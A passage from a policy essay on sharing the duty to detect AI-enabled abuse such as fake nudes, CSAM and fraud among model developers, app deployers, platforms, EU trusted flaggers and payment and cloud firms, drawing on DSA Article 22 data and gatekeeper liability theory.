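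The error rate of scanning and the consequences of each error matter more than whether scanning can be perfect. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion prompts a day and its classifier wrongly flags one innocent prompt in 10,000, or about 100,000 a day. If the only consequence is a refusal, most affected users will be briefly annoyed and rephrase the question. If the company has to report each flagged user to an authority, it will send more than 36 million mistaken reports a year, well above the total NCMEC received from all companies in 2024. Human reviewers could remove many of them, but the company would need an enormous staff. A duty to screen requests and refuse the abusive ones is therefore much more practical than a duty to report everyone the software flags.

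Even a duty to refuse works only when the request itself reveals the abuse. A developer can usually recognize abuse in an instruction to undress the woman in a photograph, but not in a request for a firm letter demanding payment, which a landlord and an extortionist could make in the same words.

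## The case for accredited third parties, and the record of trusted flaggers

A company that sees only a request or a picture often lacks the fact that makes it abusive. The victim usually knows that fact, and so does an organisation she has asked for help. The French charity e-Enfance runs 3018, a national helpline for young people, whose staff include psychologists, lawyers and former police officers. According to e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025*, they spend 60 to 75 minutes on an average report. In that time they can find out that the girl in a nude picture is sixteen and never agreed to it, whereas a platform's reviewer may have only the file and a one-line complaint.

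Outside experts may also know the law better than a company's reviewers, who have to cover every subject in dozens of countries. The Central Bank of Ireland, for example, reports scams to platforms and can check whether the firm in an investment advertisement has a licence.

Experts also have less reason than platforms to hesitate, because a platform loses revenue whenever it removes a paid advertisement. Meta projected that up to 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained. The Lithuanian research group Debunk.org repeats the figure in its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*.

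A regulator can vet a few dozen expert bodies and withdraw accreditation from any that report carelessly, which it cannot do with the public. For the complaints that get special treatment, accreditation reduces the risk that worried the American court in *Zeran*, that people would use complaints in bad faith to get posts removed. It also does not require the state to order companies to search everybody's posts.

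### From hotlines and YouTube to Article 22

Child-protection hotlines have notified hosts of illegal material since the 1990s. The German internet industry's association, eco, has run one for 30 years. Members of the public report material to it, and its staff assess the material under German law and notify the host if they consider it illegal. According to eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026), many platforms came to treat hotlines in the international network INHOPE as trusted partners, although no law required it.

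YouTube applied the idea to a much wider range of material. *On Trusted Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) describes a scheme open to individuals, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Members got priority review, a tool for flagging many videos at once and some feedback on YouTube's decisions. They reported breaches of YouTube's guidelines, not of national law, and had to keep what they learned confidential.

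Other companies set up similar schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the European Commission counted 47 of them. Platforms ran 31, civil-society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. The organisers often chose members by reputation. A user whose video was removed had little chance of learning that a privileged group had reported it, or why that group had the privilege.

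The Commission encouraged platforms to work with trusted flaggers in a 2017 policy paper and a 2018 recommendation. Article 22 of the DSA then gave the practice a legal basis. Voluntary schemes can continue alongside it.

### What the status gives, and what it leaves out

Any organisation based in the EU can apply to its country's Digital Services Coordinator for trusted flagger status. It must show that it has expertise in finding and reporting a particular kind of illegal content, is independent of platforms, and prepares its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. The coordinator awards the status for named areas of expertise. Platforms in every member state must then recognise it, as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), explains.

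Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Application Form and Guidance* (2024) states that platforms must take the "necessary technical and organisational measures" to give trusted flaggers' notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. The Digital Services Act gives no deadline in hours.

Platforms still have sole responsibility for deciding what happens to flagged content, as the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms. A trusted flagger that is certain a picture is illegal can get a faster answer than an ordinary user, but it cannot make the platform remove it.

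Each flagger must publish a report at least once a year on the notices it sent and what platforms did about them. If a flagger sends a platform a significant number of vague, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform must tell the coordinator. The coordinator can suspend the flagger's status during an investigation and revoke it afterwards, once the flagger has had a chance to respond.

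Article 22 does not oblige trusted flaggers to look for anything. The Commission's website describes them as "responsible for detecting potentially illegal content", but the law sets no quota and names no service that they must monitor. A flagger that sent no notices all year would not have breached any duty to detect. Article 22 gives a privilege to organisations that choose to look, and it requires platforms to deal promptly with what those organisations report.

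Copyright holders have a stronger position than trusted flaggers. Under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, a content-sharing service can be liable for an unauthorised upload unless it acts swiftly on notices and works diligently to keep out specific works that rights holders have flagged, as *Unresolved concerns regarding the regulations for trusted flaggers* explains. A film studio can therefore get a service to search for copies. A child-protection charity with trusted status cannot do this under Article 22, even for an image that the platform has already agreed is illegal.

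### A small system with some large results

By 6 November 2026, regulators had accredited 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 EU member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). That is almost twice as many as a year earlier. They include child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers, private anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies.

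Trusted flaggers submit only about 0.1 per cent of the notices that the largest platforms receive, according to draft Commission guidelines quoted by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. The German digital-industry association BVDW (2026) points out that many smaller platforms have received very few notices from trusted flaggers, or none.

The number of notices understates what some flaggers achieve, because a single report can cover a network of accounts. Debunk.org searches Meta's public ad library for fraud and looks for pages that promote the same websites. Between April and December 2025 it sent Meta 1,468 reports, which led to the removal of 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million ads. One group of ads used deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and fabricated news segments to promote an illegal gambling game called Chicken Road.

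Meta acted on all but three of the reports, a success rate of 99.8 per cent. This is good evidence that Debunk.org works carefully, but it does not quite measure how well the group judges legality. Debunk.org looked for breaches of Meta's own standards, which Meta can enforce without deciding whether anything is illegal.

The results on speed were worse. Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide, and the weekly average ranged from 7.4 to 332.8 hours, or almost two weeks. One fraud that Debunk.org investigated offered fake refunds to people who had already lost money to other scams. Its advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours each, so many had probably finished before Meta decided. Removing the pages still had some value, because it stopped them from placing more advertisements.

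Trusted flaggers have a more mixed record in child protection. e-Enfance became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024 and says it sends social media platforms more notices than any other flagger in Europe. Its 2025 results varied widely by service.

| Service | Notices from e-Enfance | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
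| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The table leaves out Google's Blogger because e-Enfance's figures for it do not add up. Excluding TikTok, the services in the table removed just under half of what e-Enfance reported. X replied to every notice but removed less than a quarter of the material, so a high response rate is weak evidence that victims got what they needed.

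A refusal does not show whether the charity or the platform was wrong. The charity may have misjudged some posts, and the material it finds on X may differ from what it finds on TikTok. But the same organisation prepared all of these notices, and if it were simply careless, TikTok would presumably have rejected more than the one in six it did. Differences between the platforms probably explain much of the gap in refusal rates.

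Some platforms responded by blocking the material only in France, which e-Enfance considers inadequate. But the EFF has warned platforms not to rely on a flagger's notice to judge whether something is illegal in other member states. That warning makes sense for an insult that one country punishes and another permits, but it is a poor reason to keep a sexual image of a French sixteen-year-old available in Belgium.

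Germany's main consumer federation, vzbv, has been a trusted flagger since June 2025, and its experience is less encouraging. *The Trusted Flagger system still has issues* (2026), published by the technology news site heise online, describes one of its cases. A supposed animal sanctuary on the verge of bankruptcy advertised "handmade" cow shoes for €25, which were on sale on Temu for €3. Facebook took seven days to react. AliExpress removed nothing after the federation's three reports in 2025, even though one concerned a children's toy banned throughout the EU. The federation has also complained to the German regulator about Google, whose subsidiary YouTube pioneered trusted flagging.

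It is harder to establish whether trusted flagger status itself makes a difference. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, conclude that it makes platforms act faster and more often. They interviewed eight people from seven accredited organisations, about 15 per cent of those on the list in autumn 2025, and held a workshop with some of them. They did not interview platforms or regulators, so the conclusion rests on what flaggers had noticed.

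A better test would compare how platforms handle similar notices from flaggers and from ordinary users, but it would still require agreement on how to measure speed. Participants in the workshop disagreed about whether to measure from when they send a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it, and platforms never acknowledge some notices.

### Ten links at a time

One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that accreditation had taken six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work. It had to supply financial records, organisational details and proof of its legal and language skills. eco reports that some regulators have accredited several applicants within months, while others have large backlogs and publish no timetable.

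Accredited flaggers meet a different reporting form on each platform. One interviewee described a platform that sent a link to a form that expired after an hour and accepted at most ten web addresses. Another said that Meta's form accepted 20, and that reporting by email, as they had done before, was quicker. Some flaggers squeezed extra addresses into the comments box, then worried that these would never reach the platform's records. Debunk.org's reports to Meta covered an average of 18 pages each, just below the limit of 20, so the number of reports may reflect the form's limit more than the number of separate frauds.

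The limits particularly hinder work on automated abuse. Lina Ehrig, who heads the digital team at the German consumer federation, complained to heise online that fraudsters generate advertisements automatically while flaggers have to report them by hand, in one case on a form with room for ten advertisements. She thinks a marketplace that has already rejected an offer should stop essentially identical ones from appearing. A flagger's notice would then oblige the platform to search for further copies, as a copyright holder's notice already can.

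e-Enfance found everything from dedicated portals, where it could follow the progress of each notice, to sites with no working way to report anything. A portal helps flaggers but does not guarantee removals. TikTok and Discord both have one, yet Discord removed less than half of what the charity reported. Telegram, which offers only a dedicated address or form and no way to track a notice, removed four fifths.

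Many notices also seem to be missing from the Commission's public database of moderation decisions. One organisation had sent platforms dozens of reports and thought that fewer than ten appeared there. A likely reason is that platforms record removals as breaches of their own rules, even when the flagger reported a breach of the law. When another flagger cited specific laws in its notices, the platform replied only that the material did not violate its terms of service.

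These gaps make it difficult for a regulator to check whether platforms give flaggers any priority. They also matter to users. One interviewee complained that large pages it had reported kept returning, some after three removals. Without a reliable record of each notice and decision, an outsider cannot tell whether the owners exploited the appeals process or had valid appeals.

The European Commission has tried to address these problems in guidance. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) on 29 May and consulted on them until 10 July. It planned to adopt the final version in the second half of the year, but the guidelines were still in draft in mid-November, according to Jahangir.

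The draft recommends that platforms give flaggers dedicated channels and an automated interface for sending notices in bulk, and that they process flaggers' notices faster, on average, than other notices about the same type of content. The Commission also wants platforms to tell users when a trusted flagger's notice led to a restriction.

Industry associations accept the aim but object to many of the details. BVDW argues that Article 22 requires priority treatment and leaves the technical means to each company. It fears that regulators and auditors will treat the guidelines as binding, although they have no legal force. eco adds that Article 22 lets flaggers use the same reporting system as everyone else, so the Commission cannot require a separate channel.

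They have a good argument about the automated interface, which the article does not mention and which a small platform with no flagger notices hardly needs. The argument is weaker for a company like Meta. The article demands whatever measures are necessary to give priority, and a form with room for 20 addresses hardly seems to give priority to somebody who has found 26,000 fraudulent pages. BVDW would also prefer to measure speed by the median, since a few complex cases can distort an average. That is sensible, but a median would conceal delays like the ten Debunk.org reports that took Meta about two weeks, so platforms could publish both the median and the average.

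### Who pays, and who is independent

The DSA gives flaggers no money. At the pace e-Enfance reports, its 4,150 removal requests in 2025 would have taken about 4,150 to 5,200 hours, or roughly three people's full-time work. Several of the organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed had no budget for flagging, and staff fitted it in around their other duties. One interviewee knew of groups that chose not to apply because they would not be paid.

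This affects which kinds of abuse get attention. A copyright owner can pay a firm to find pirated films because each removal may protect its sales. A teenager whose classmate has made a fake nude of her cannot hire anybody, so she depends on a charity having the time. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that groups without an organisation to represent them will be left behind while everyone assumes the DSA has helped them. Euroconsumers similarly complains that consumer organisations are badly under-represented despite their knowledge of scams.

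Platforms are the obvious source of funding for trusted flaggers, but taking their money could compromise the independence that justifies trusted flagger status. Brandstätter (2025), in *EU guidance on Digital Services Act ‘trusted flaggers’ has big questions*, identified this as a central problem for the Commission's guidance. One flagger had to show that it received little or no money from platforms before its regulator would accredit it. Under the draft guidelines, which are less strict, platform funding does not in itself rule out independence. That would help established hotlines, some of which already have platform support.

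The more relaxed approach is reasonable for work like identifying CSAM, where the legal standard is fairly clear and a hotline would gain little by misjudging a file. The greater risk is that flaggers may not complain about companies that fund them. The German consumer federation complained to a regulator about Google, but a charity that relies on Google for its rent might hesitate to do the same, and checking the accuracy of its notices would not reveal that.

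e-Enfance proposes a European fund for flaggers that protect fundamental rights. The largest platforms and search engines would pay into it, much as they already pay an annual fee towards the cost of the Commission's supervision. Because the money would come from a common fund, no company could punish a critic by withdrawing its grant. This is the most promising remedy so far, but the charity wants the fund to consider the number of notices each flagger sends, among other criteria. That would reward flaggers for sending more of them, including doubtful ones. Payment for staff and for demonstrated accuracy would be safer.

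Some flaggers think the whole arrangement is unfair. One interviewee felt that platforms were handing responsibility for illegal content to charities while keeping the profits from what users post. A levy would address the complaint about money, but not the deeper complaint that companies should find more of the abuse themselves.

Some experts also have revenue at stake, because Article 22 requires independence from platforms but not from paying clients. An anti-piracy firm, for example, works for copyright owners, who may prefer too many removals to too few. The draft guidelines therefore suggest closer scrutiny of private bodies without a public-interest mission. eco replies that commercial firms have reason to be accurate, since they annoy clients with false reports and could lose their trusted flagger status. Both arguments are plausible, and a firm's error rate would be more informative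 than its legal form.

That error rate is currently hard to obtain. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which includes technology companies and human-rights groups, wants platforms to publish how many flagger notices they accept and reject. It also objects that the status has no end date, so an organisation could keep its privileged access long after its funding, staff or purpose had changed. GNI is particularly concerned about government-linked flaggers and would make them reapply every two years.

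Regular reviews would be useful for other flaggers too, provided that renewal is much simpler than the first application. An unpaid charity that had to spend 200 hours on paperwork every two years might well give up. A regulator could instead look at a sample of the charity's notices and platforms' reasons for refusing any of them.

### Could outside experts watch AI services?

Trusted flaggers can report only the abuse they find themselves or hear about from others. Debunk.org can find fraudulent advertisements because Meta publishes advertisements in a searchable library, and e-Enfance hears about abusive posts from victims. Private messaging is already a problem for trusted flaggers, because Article 22 does not apply to it and each company follows its own procedures. More than half of e-Enfance's removal requests in 2025 (2,199 of 4,150) concerned private messaging services.

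Chatbot conversations are even less accessible, because normally only the user and the company can see them, and the eventual victim may not know they took place. Opening them to accredited charities would be far more intrusive than letting charities search public advertisements.

Article 22 of the DSA would not help much even if outsiders found abuse. It applies to online platforms, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. As worded, the article does not require OpenAI to give trusted flaggers' notices priority, although the DSA lists cooperation with trusted flaggers among the measures that very large search engines can take against systemic risks.

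Flaggers could still send developers the public content they find. If Debunk.org found a deepfake of Ronaldo, it could report it to the company whose model made it as well as to Meta, and the developer might then close the account responsible. That would work only if the file carried some sign of its origin, such as an invisible watermark. The developer would have no account to close if the model were open-weight.

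Outsiders can also test the model itself, which requires no access to anyone's conversations. In Britain, however, a tester who got a model to produce CSAM would have committed a crime. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs the British hotline, to carry out such tests. They could check whether models can generate CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent.

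This is a good use of outside expertise. Hotline analysts know what abusers ask for and can recognise the results. Their tests could expose a weakness before anyone exploits it. They could examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, though a flaw found after release would remain in every copy already downloaded. The method resembles the Commission's test purchases on Temu.

The British plan permitted testing but did not oblige developers to submit their models. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory. If testing is voluntary, the companies that take part will probably be those that already take care, not the makers of nudification apps. Testing also cannot identify people who are abusing a model already in use.

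Heather Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, proposes bringing in experts after a company has found a possible threat of violence. It begins with the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reviewed them. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat.

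American law would have left that choice to OpenAI as well. Under the Stored Communications Act, a company may disclose a user's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not have to. Van Dort proposes a duty to send serious threats to a tipline modelled on the one for CSAM. The tipline could consult an independent body of experts, which would decide whether to inform the police.

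Under Van Dort's proposal, the company would find the threat and experts would decide what to do about it, the reverse of the trusted flagger system, in which outsiders find the abuse and the company decides. Specialists in violence should be better at assessing a threat than a software company's staff, and they would not have to worry about bad publicity or losing a customer. They could also compare cases from several companies, which no single company can do.

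The panel's mistakes would be more serious than a flagger's, however. A platform can reject a flagger's mistaken notice or restore the post, but a mistake by the panel may send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. Van Dort acknowledges this danger and expects expert screening to reduce it. She also accepts that the law might not settle difficult cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

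How well the panel worked would depend on what companies had to refer to it. Van Dort suggests content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, but this could overwhelm a small panel with false alarms. If employees filtered the flags first, the company would again be making the judgement that the panel was supposed to take over. A narrower rule might require companies to refer a case whenever they ban an account over violence. That would have covered the Tumbler Ridge suspect, and the number of cases should be manageable.

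The panel would also need the whole conversation, because a single alarming sentence may come from fiction. Van Dort believes that CSAM reports are already required to include the complete communication, but the American statute lets the company decide most of what a report contains, so a law on threats would have to be stricter. As with de Mello Barreto's central channel, developers could also avoid difficult cases by looking for fewer of them.

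## The case for dividing the duty among several layers

Platforms, model developers and outside experts each find abuse that the others miss, which is a good reason to require more than one of them to look for it. But every additional search costs money and means inspecting more innocent people's material, and it may find little that an earlier search missed. Two ideas from legal theory help decide when the extra effort is worthwhile.

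### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the money spent on avoiding them. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) concluded in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that this generally means putting the costs of accidents or pollution on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Curl and Rozenshtein apply this least-cost avoider rule to AI. According to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi also counted the costs of spreading losses and administering the rules. Administrative costs matter here because a filter may cost a small app company very little, but a regulator would have to supervise thousands of such companies.

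For deliberate abuse, the least-cost avoider is usually the abuser. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) points out that a malicious user can refrain from uploading a deepfake sex video at no cost, whereas a platform must buy software or pay staff to find it. But the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on an abuser who is anonymous, lives abroad or has no money. Lawmakers therefore look for the company that can prevent the abuse most cheaply.

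It is often unclear which company could prevent abuse at the lowest cost. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of the abuse on whichever company can most easily bargain with the others to get the lowest-cost preventer to act. A developer that had to pay for abuse of its model could, for instance, require app companies by contract to filter. Lawmakers would not need to establish in advance whose filter was cheaper.

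No layer of detection catches all abuse, so a second layer can be worth having even if it costs more than the first, provided it catches enough of what the first misses. This differs from the simplest version of the theory, in which only one party needs to act, as when two barges are about to collide and it is enough for one of them to turn.

### When to hold a gatekeeper responsible

In Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit a wrong but might have prevented it. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied his four conditions to the internet:

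- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers would prefer to go elsewhere.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took account of the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

A company's commercial incentive to act depends partly on who the victim is. Spier and Van Loo note that platforms have some commercial interest in protecting their users, who may leave if they are harmed, but much less in protecting "involuntary bystanders", who can be harmed without ever using the platform. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest for this group, which includes people who appear in deepfakes. The same reasoning applies to the app in the student's case, because its customer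 is the student, not the classmate.

The condition about reliability favours platforms over developers. If a hosted model refuses a request, the user can download an open-weight model and try again. Giving up a platform is harder, because the student wants his classmates to see the picture and they are on Instagram. A fraudster likewise has to place advertisements where potential victims will see them.

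Kraakman distinguished three gatekeeper roles, which suggest that layers need not all have the same duty. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, as an online service does when it reports CSAM to NCMEC. A bouncer turns people away, for example by closing an account. A chaperone monitors a client throughout a long relationship, which requires much more knowledge and effort. A cloud company could reasonably act as a bouncer once it learned that a customer was running a nudification site, without having to chaperone every customer that rents a machine.

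### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how to decide whether to add a second layer. Suppose each successful abuse does harm worth 100. A developer can stop 60 per cent of attempts by spending 20 per attempt. A platform can stop 50 per cent of the attempts that reach it, at a cost of 15 for every attempt made, including those that never reach it.

If the two layers work independently, the developer stops 60 attempts in every 100 and the platform stops half of the remaining 40. Together they stop 80 per cent at a combined cost of 35. The table shows the net gain per attempt, which is the harm prevented minus the cost. The right-hand column assumes that enough abusers have switched to open-weight models to reduce the developer's share to 20 per cent.

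| Who acts | Developer stops 60% | Developer stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Platform alone | 50 − 15 = 35 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Both | 80 − 35 = 45 | 60 − 35 = 25 |

At these costs, dividing the duty makes sense only if the developer can stop between 40 and 70 per cent of attempts. Below 40 per cent, the platform should act alone, because the developer adds too little to justify its cost. Above 70 per cent, the developer leaves too little for the platform to find.

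The result for open-weight models changes if the law treats developers differently depending on how they release their models. Suppose that a third of attempts go through hosted models, whose developers still stop 60 per cent, and the rest go through open-weight models, whose developers stop none. Developers again stop an average of 20 per cent. But if only the developers of hosted models have to search, the cost of 20 applies only to that third of attempts, and the average net gain is about 38. This is slightly better than leaving everything to the platform. The spread of open-weight models is therefore not in itself a reason to exempt developers that host their models.

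The gain from having both layers is also small, only 5 more than the developer achieves alone, and several things the example leaves out could eliminate it.

One layer may put less effort into detection because another is also doing it. If the developer cut its spending from 20 to 15 and stopped only 40 per cent of attempts, the two layers together would stop 70 per cent at a cost of 30. The net gain would be 40, the same as if the developer had spent the full 20 and the platform had spent nothing.

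The layers may also miss the same cases, because a disguise that fools one classifier may fool another. In the original example, the two layers together must stop more than 75 per cent of cases for the second to be worthwhile, and they would stop only 80 per cent even if they searched independently.

The best division of the duty also depends on when the platform detects the abuse. If a picture has already done half its harm by the time the platform removes it, the platform's search costs 15 per attempt but prevents only 10 of additional harm, so the developer should act alone. A fraudulent advertisement that the platform checks before publication has done no harm yet, so the best division can differ between types of abuse even on the same platform.

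Finally, the example counts only the companies' costs. Two searches will usually flag more innocent people than one, and a full calculation would have to include the harm to them.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to specify the harm first, then find the company in the supply chain best placed to prevent it. They recommend considering how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. Controls on chips, computing and training data cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, so they suit harms that are recognisable without much context. App companies and platforms can target a particular use more precisely, but they must monitor what people do, which is difficult on a large scale.

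Curl and Rozenshtein propose a framework, not a bill, under which deployers would answer for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users would answer for sophisticated misuse that deployers could not have anticipated. Platforms would deal with content that clearly meets the criteria for removal, but would not have to make judgements they cannot make reliably at scale. Many cases would depend on what counts as foreseeable. In some the answer is already fairly clear, since anybody who launches a photo-editing app in 2026 can foresee that users will ask it to undress people.

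They also suggest that the rule may place responsibility for intentional misuse on the end user, though they accept that this works poorly when offenders are hard to identify. Spier and Van Loo have the more convincing answer for anonymous abuse, because a rule that relies on punishing offenders does little to protect victims when the offenders can't be found.

In 2024, the Biden administration sought voluntary commitments from companies to curb intimate image abuse. Model developers promised to keep abusive images out of their training data, remove nude images from the data for certain models, and test repeatedly whether their models would produce abusive images. Payment companies agreed to help restrict payment services for businesses that produced or published such images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agreed to prohibit tools designed to make them. Microsoft planned to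 clear Bing's search results of copies of images that victims had reported.

Working through one harm in this way identifies companies that a debate about platforms and developers can overlook. A nudification site needs code, customers and a way to take payment, and may depend on a different company for each. This approach can also avoid duplicated work. If the organisation that compiles a training dataset removes abusive images from it, every developer that uses the dataset benefits. That organisation may not be able to recognise the images, but StopNCII, a service that works with victims, holds a database that can help identify them.

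A developer that cleans its training data still needs to test the model and filter its output, because a model that has learned from lawful nudes and ordinary portraits may be able to combine them into a fake nude of someone who appears in neither. The 2024 commitments were voluntary, so companies that build their business on abusive images had no reason to join.

### What deployers owe, and to whom

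A deployer decides what its app is for and how people can use it, so it can sometimes prevent abuse without having to search for it. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an image generator that replaces the open text box with menus for artistic style and medium. A user who can only choose from options such as "cubist" and "oil painting" cannot ask for a nude of a classmate.

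In 2024, developers controlled deployers mainly through contracts. The Center reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta in February and again about six months later. Many developers' terms required businesses that built on their models to follow an acceptable-use policy, and some required them to tell users they were dealing with AI. But outsiders had little evidence that anyone enforced these terms. By the second review, none of the six companies had made the changes the Center recommended in February.

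One gap was that users' complaints might never reach the model's developer. Snapchat's chatbot My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, but a user who reported a bad answer through the app reached only Snapchat. OpenAI and Microsoft had their own feedback forms, but users of other companies' apps would have had to search for them. Neither company required deployers to pass on complaints, and a deployer that was breaking the developer's rules had no incentive to forward the evidence.

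Another gap was that deployers could leave filters off, even though at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered them for free. Only Microsoft reviewed in advance requests to weaken its abuse monitoring, and it considered them for seven narrow uses. The Center wanted developers to require filters by default, let every user complain to both the developer and the deployer, explain their rules more clearly and publish how often they took action against deployers.

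Some of this has changed. OpenAI now asks deployers to attach safety identifiers to requests, and its stated policy is to cut off apps that tolerate persistent offenders. These measures help OpenAI act on abuse it detects itself, but they do not ensure that a complaint to the app reaches OpenAI. It is unclear how far the other five developers have closed the gaps.

The law has also begun to impose duties directly on deployers. The EU ban on nudification systems can apply to a photo-editing business that only licenses its model. California's AB 316, enacted in October 2025, bars a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. These rules give a deployer a reason to install safeguards even if the developer never checks compliance with their contract.

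Companies could still carry out much of the duty through contracts. In *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), the law professor Rory Van Loo describes how American law already makes large firms police their business partners. These firms must reserve the right to inspect their partners and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. A similar law for AI could require developers to check that deployers keep their filters on and forward complaints. This fits Calabresi and Melamed's advice to put the cost on whoever can bargain with the others.

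Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system of this kind creates unaccountable private power. A developer could cut off a small app company after a mistaken flag, and the company might have nobody to appeal to. A law that makes developers supervise deployers should therefore require developers to explain their decisions and give deployers a chance to respond. Contracts are much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can prohibit abuse in its licence but cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running.

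### Which layer is best placed for which abuse

CSAM is the easiest case for dividing the duty broadly, because it is illegal whatever the context and nobody has to check for consent. Hosts can find known images most easily by hash matching. A developer that runs its own model is better placed to stop new images, since it can refuse requests to generate them. Compilers of training data can screen their collections against hash lists, and hotlines can confirm whether unclassified images are CSAM. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate throughout the production chain. Under that rule, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the companies responsible, which gives each a reason to prevent the abuse.

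For intimate images of adults, the layer best placed to act changes once the image exists. Before then, the deployer and the developer can refuse requests to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, without needing to know whether that person consented. This blocks a few harmless requests, but the people who made them lose very little. Once the image exists, the platform usually needs the victim or a trusted flagger to tell it that the person did not consent. Its main task is then to remove the image quickly and find copies. A general duty on platforms to search for new intimate images would be much harder to justify.

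For fraud, by contrast, more of the duty should fall on the platform. A request for a persuasive sales email is usually innocent, so a developer can help mainly by noticing bulk requests and obvious impersonation. The platform can verify advertisers and see how many similar advertisements they have placed. It also needs legal pressure more than most gatekeepers do. Spier and Van Loo point out that platforms earn money directly from bad actors who buy advertisements, which weakens any commercial interest in protecting users from them.

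Payment companies and banks should also share the duty, because fraudsters make no money until the victim pays. According to a message in McCullagh's *How to regulate the Net?* (2005), Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley argued that holding payment companies responsible was likely to be the most effective way to end certain illegal conduct online. Cryptocurrency has since given fraudsters a way around banks, but a victim who has never used it must usually buy it first, which gives a bank or an exchange a chance to intervene.

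Cyber misuse often involves no distribution platform. An attacker who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network does not need to post anything. The developer of a hosted model is best placed to detect this misuse because it can connect a long series of requests, as Anthropic did in the spying campaign it uncovered. But people who defend networks ask for much the same help as people who attack them, so checking who the customer is may work better than refusing whole categories of request.

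If the attacker runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the duty would have to fall on the cloud company. Curl and Rozenshtein note that cloud companies already measure their customers' usage closely and can cut them off at once. But usage figures alone would rarely be enough to distinguish an attack from ordinary work, so a duty to check customers' identities and respond to warnings is more realistic than a duty to search their machines.

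Internet access companies could also share the duty. Lichtman and Posner (2009), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, questioned these companies' broad immunity for spreading worms and viruses. But access companies have developed informal rules among themselves for dealing with malicious software, so liability might add less than it first appears. They also carry an attacker's traffic without knowing which model produced it.

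### Would everyone blame someone else?

A divided duty could leave nobody responsible. In the student's case, the app company might say that the model should have refused the request, the developer might say that its contract prohibited nudification, and the platform might say that nobody had complained. Each excuse could be true, and the classmate would still have no remedy.

Financial law has had the same problem. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* explains that lawyers, investment bankers and accountants often work on the same transaction, and that their ability to prevent fraud can depend on one another. Earlier theory mostly assumed a single gatekeeper, or several that could each stop the fraud independently. Tuch found gaps in American securities law where the work was fragmented, and proposed reforms to make gatekeepers cooperate. He was writing about companies' disclosures to investors,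 where the professionals had all agreed to work on the same deal. A developer and a platform may have no relationship, so the law would have to specify what they must tell each other.

The objection is strongest against a vague duty, such as a requirement that every company in the chain take reasonable steps against abuse. It is much weaker if each company has its own task and another company's failure is no defence. A regulator could then check whether the app had its filter on and forwarded complaints, whether the developer acted on warnings about the app, and whether the platform removed the picture in time. The developer would not satisfy its duty by citing a contract clause it never enforced.

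There is precedent for refusing that excuse. Van Loo's *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020) shows that American law, including environmental, employment and consumer law, often holds large firms liable when they fail to police third parties, although many people believe that a company can avoid liability by outsourcing.

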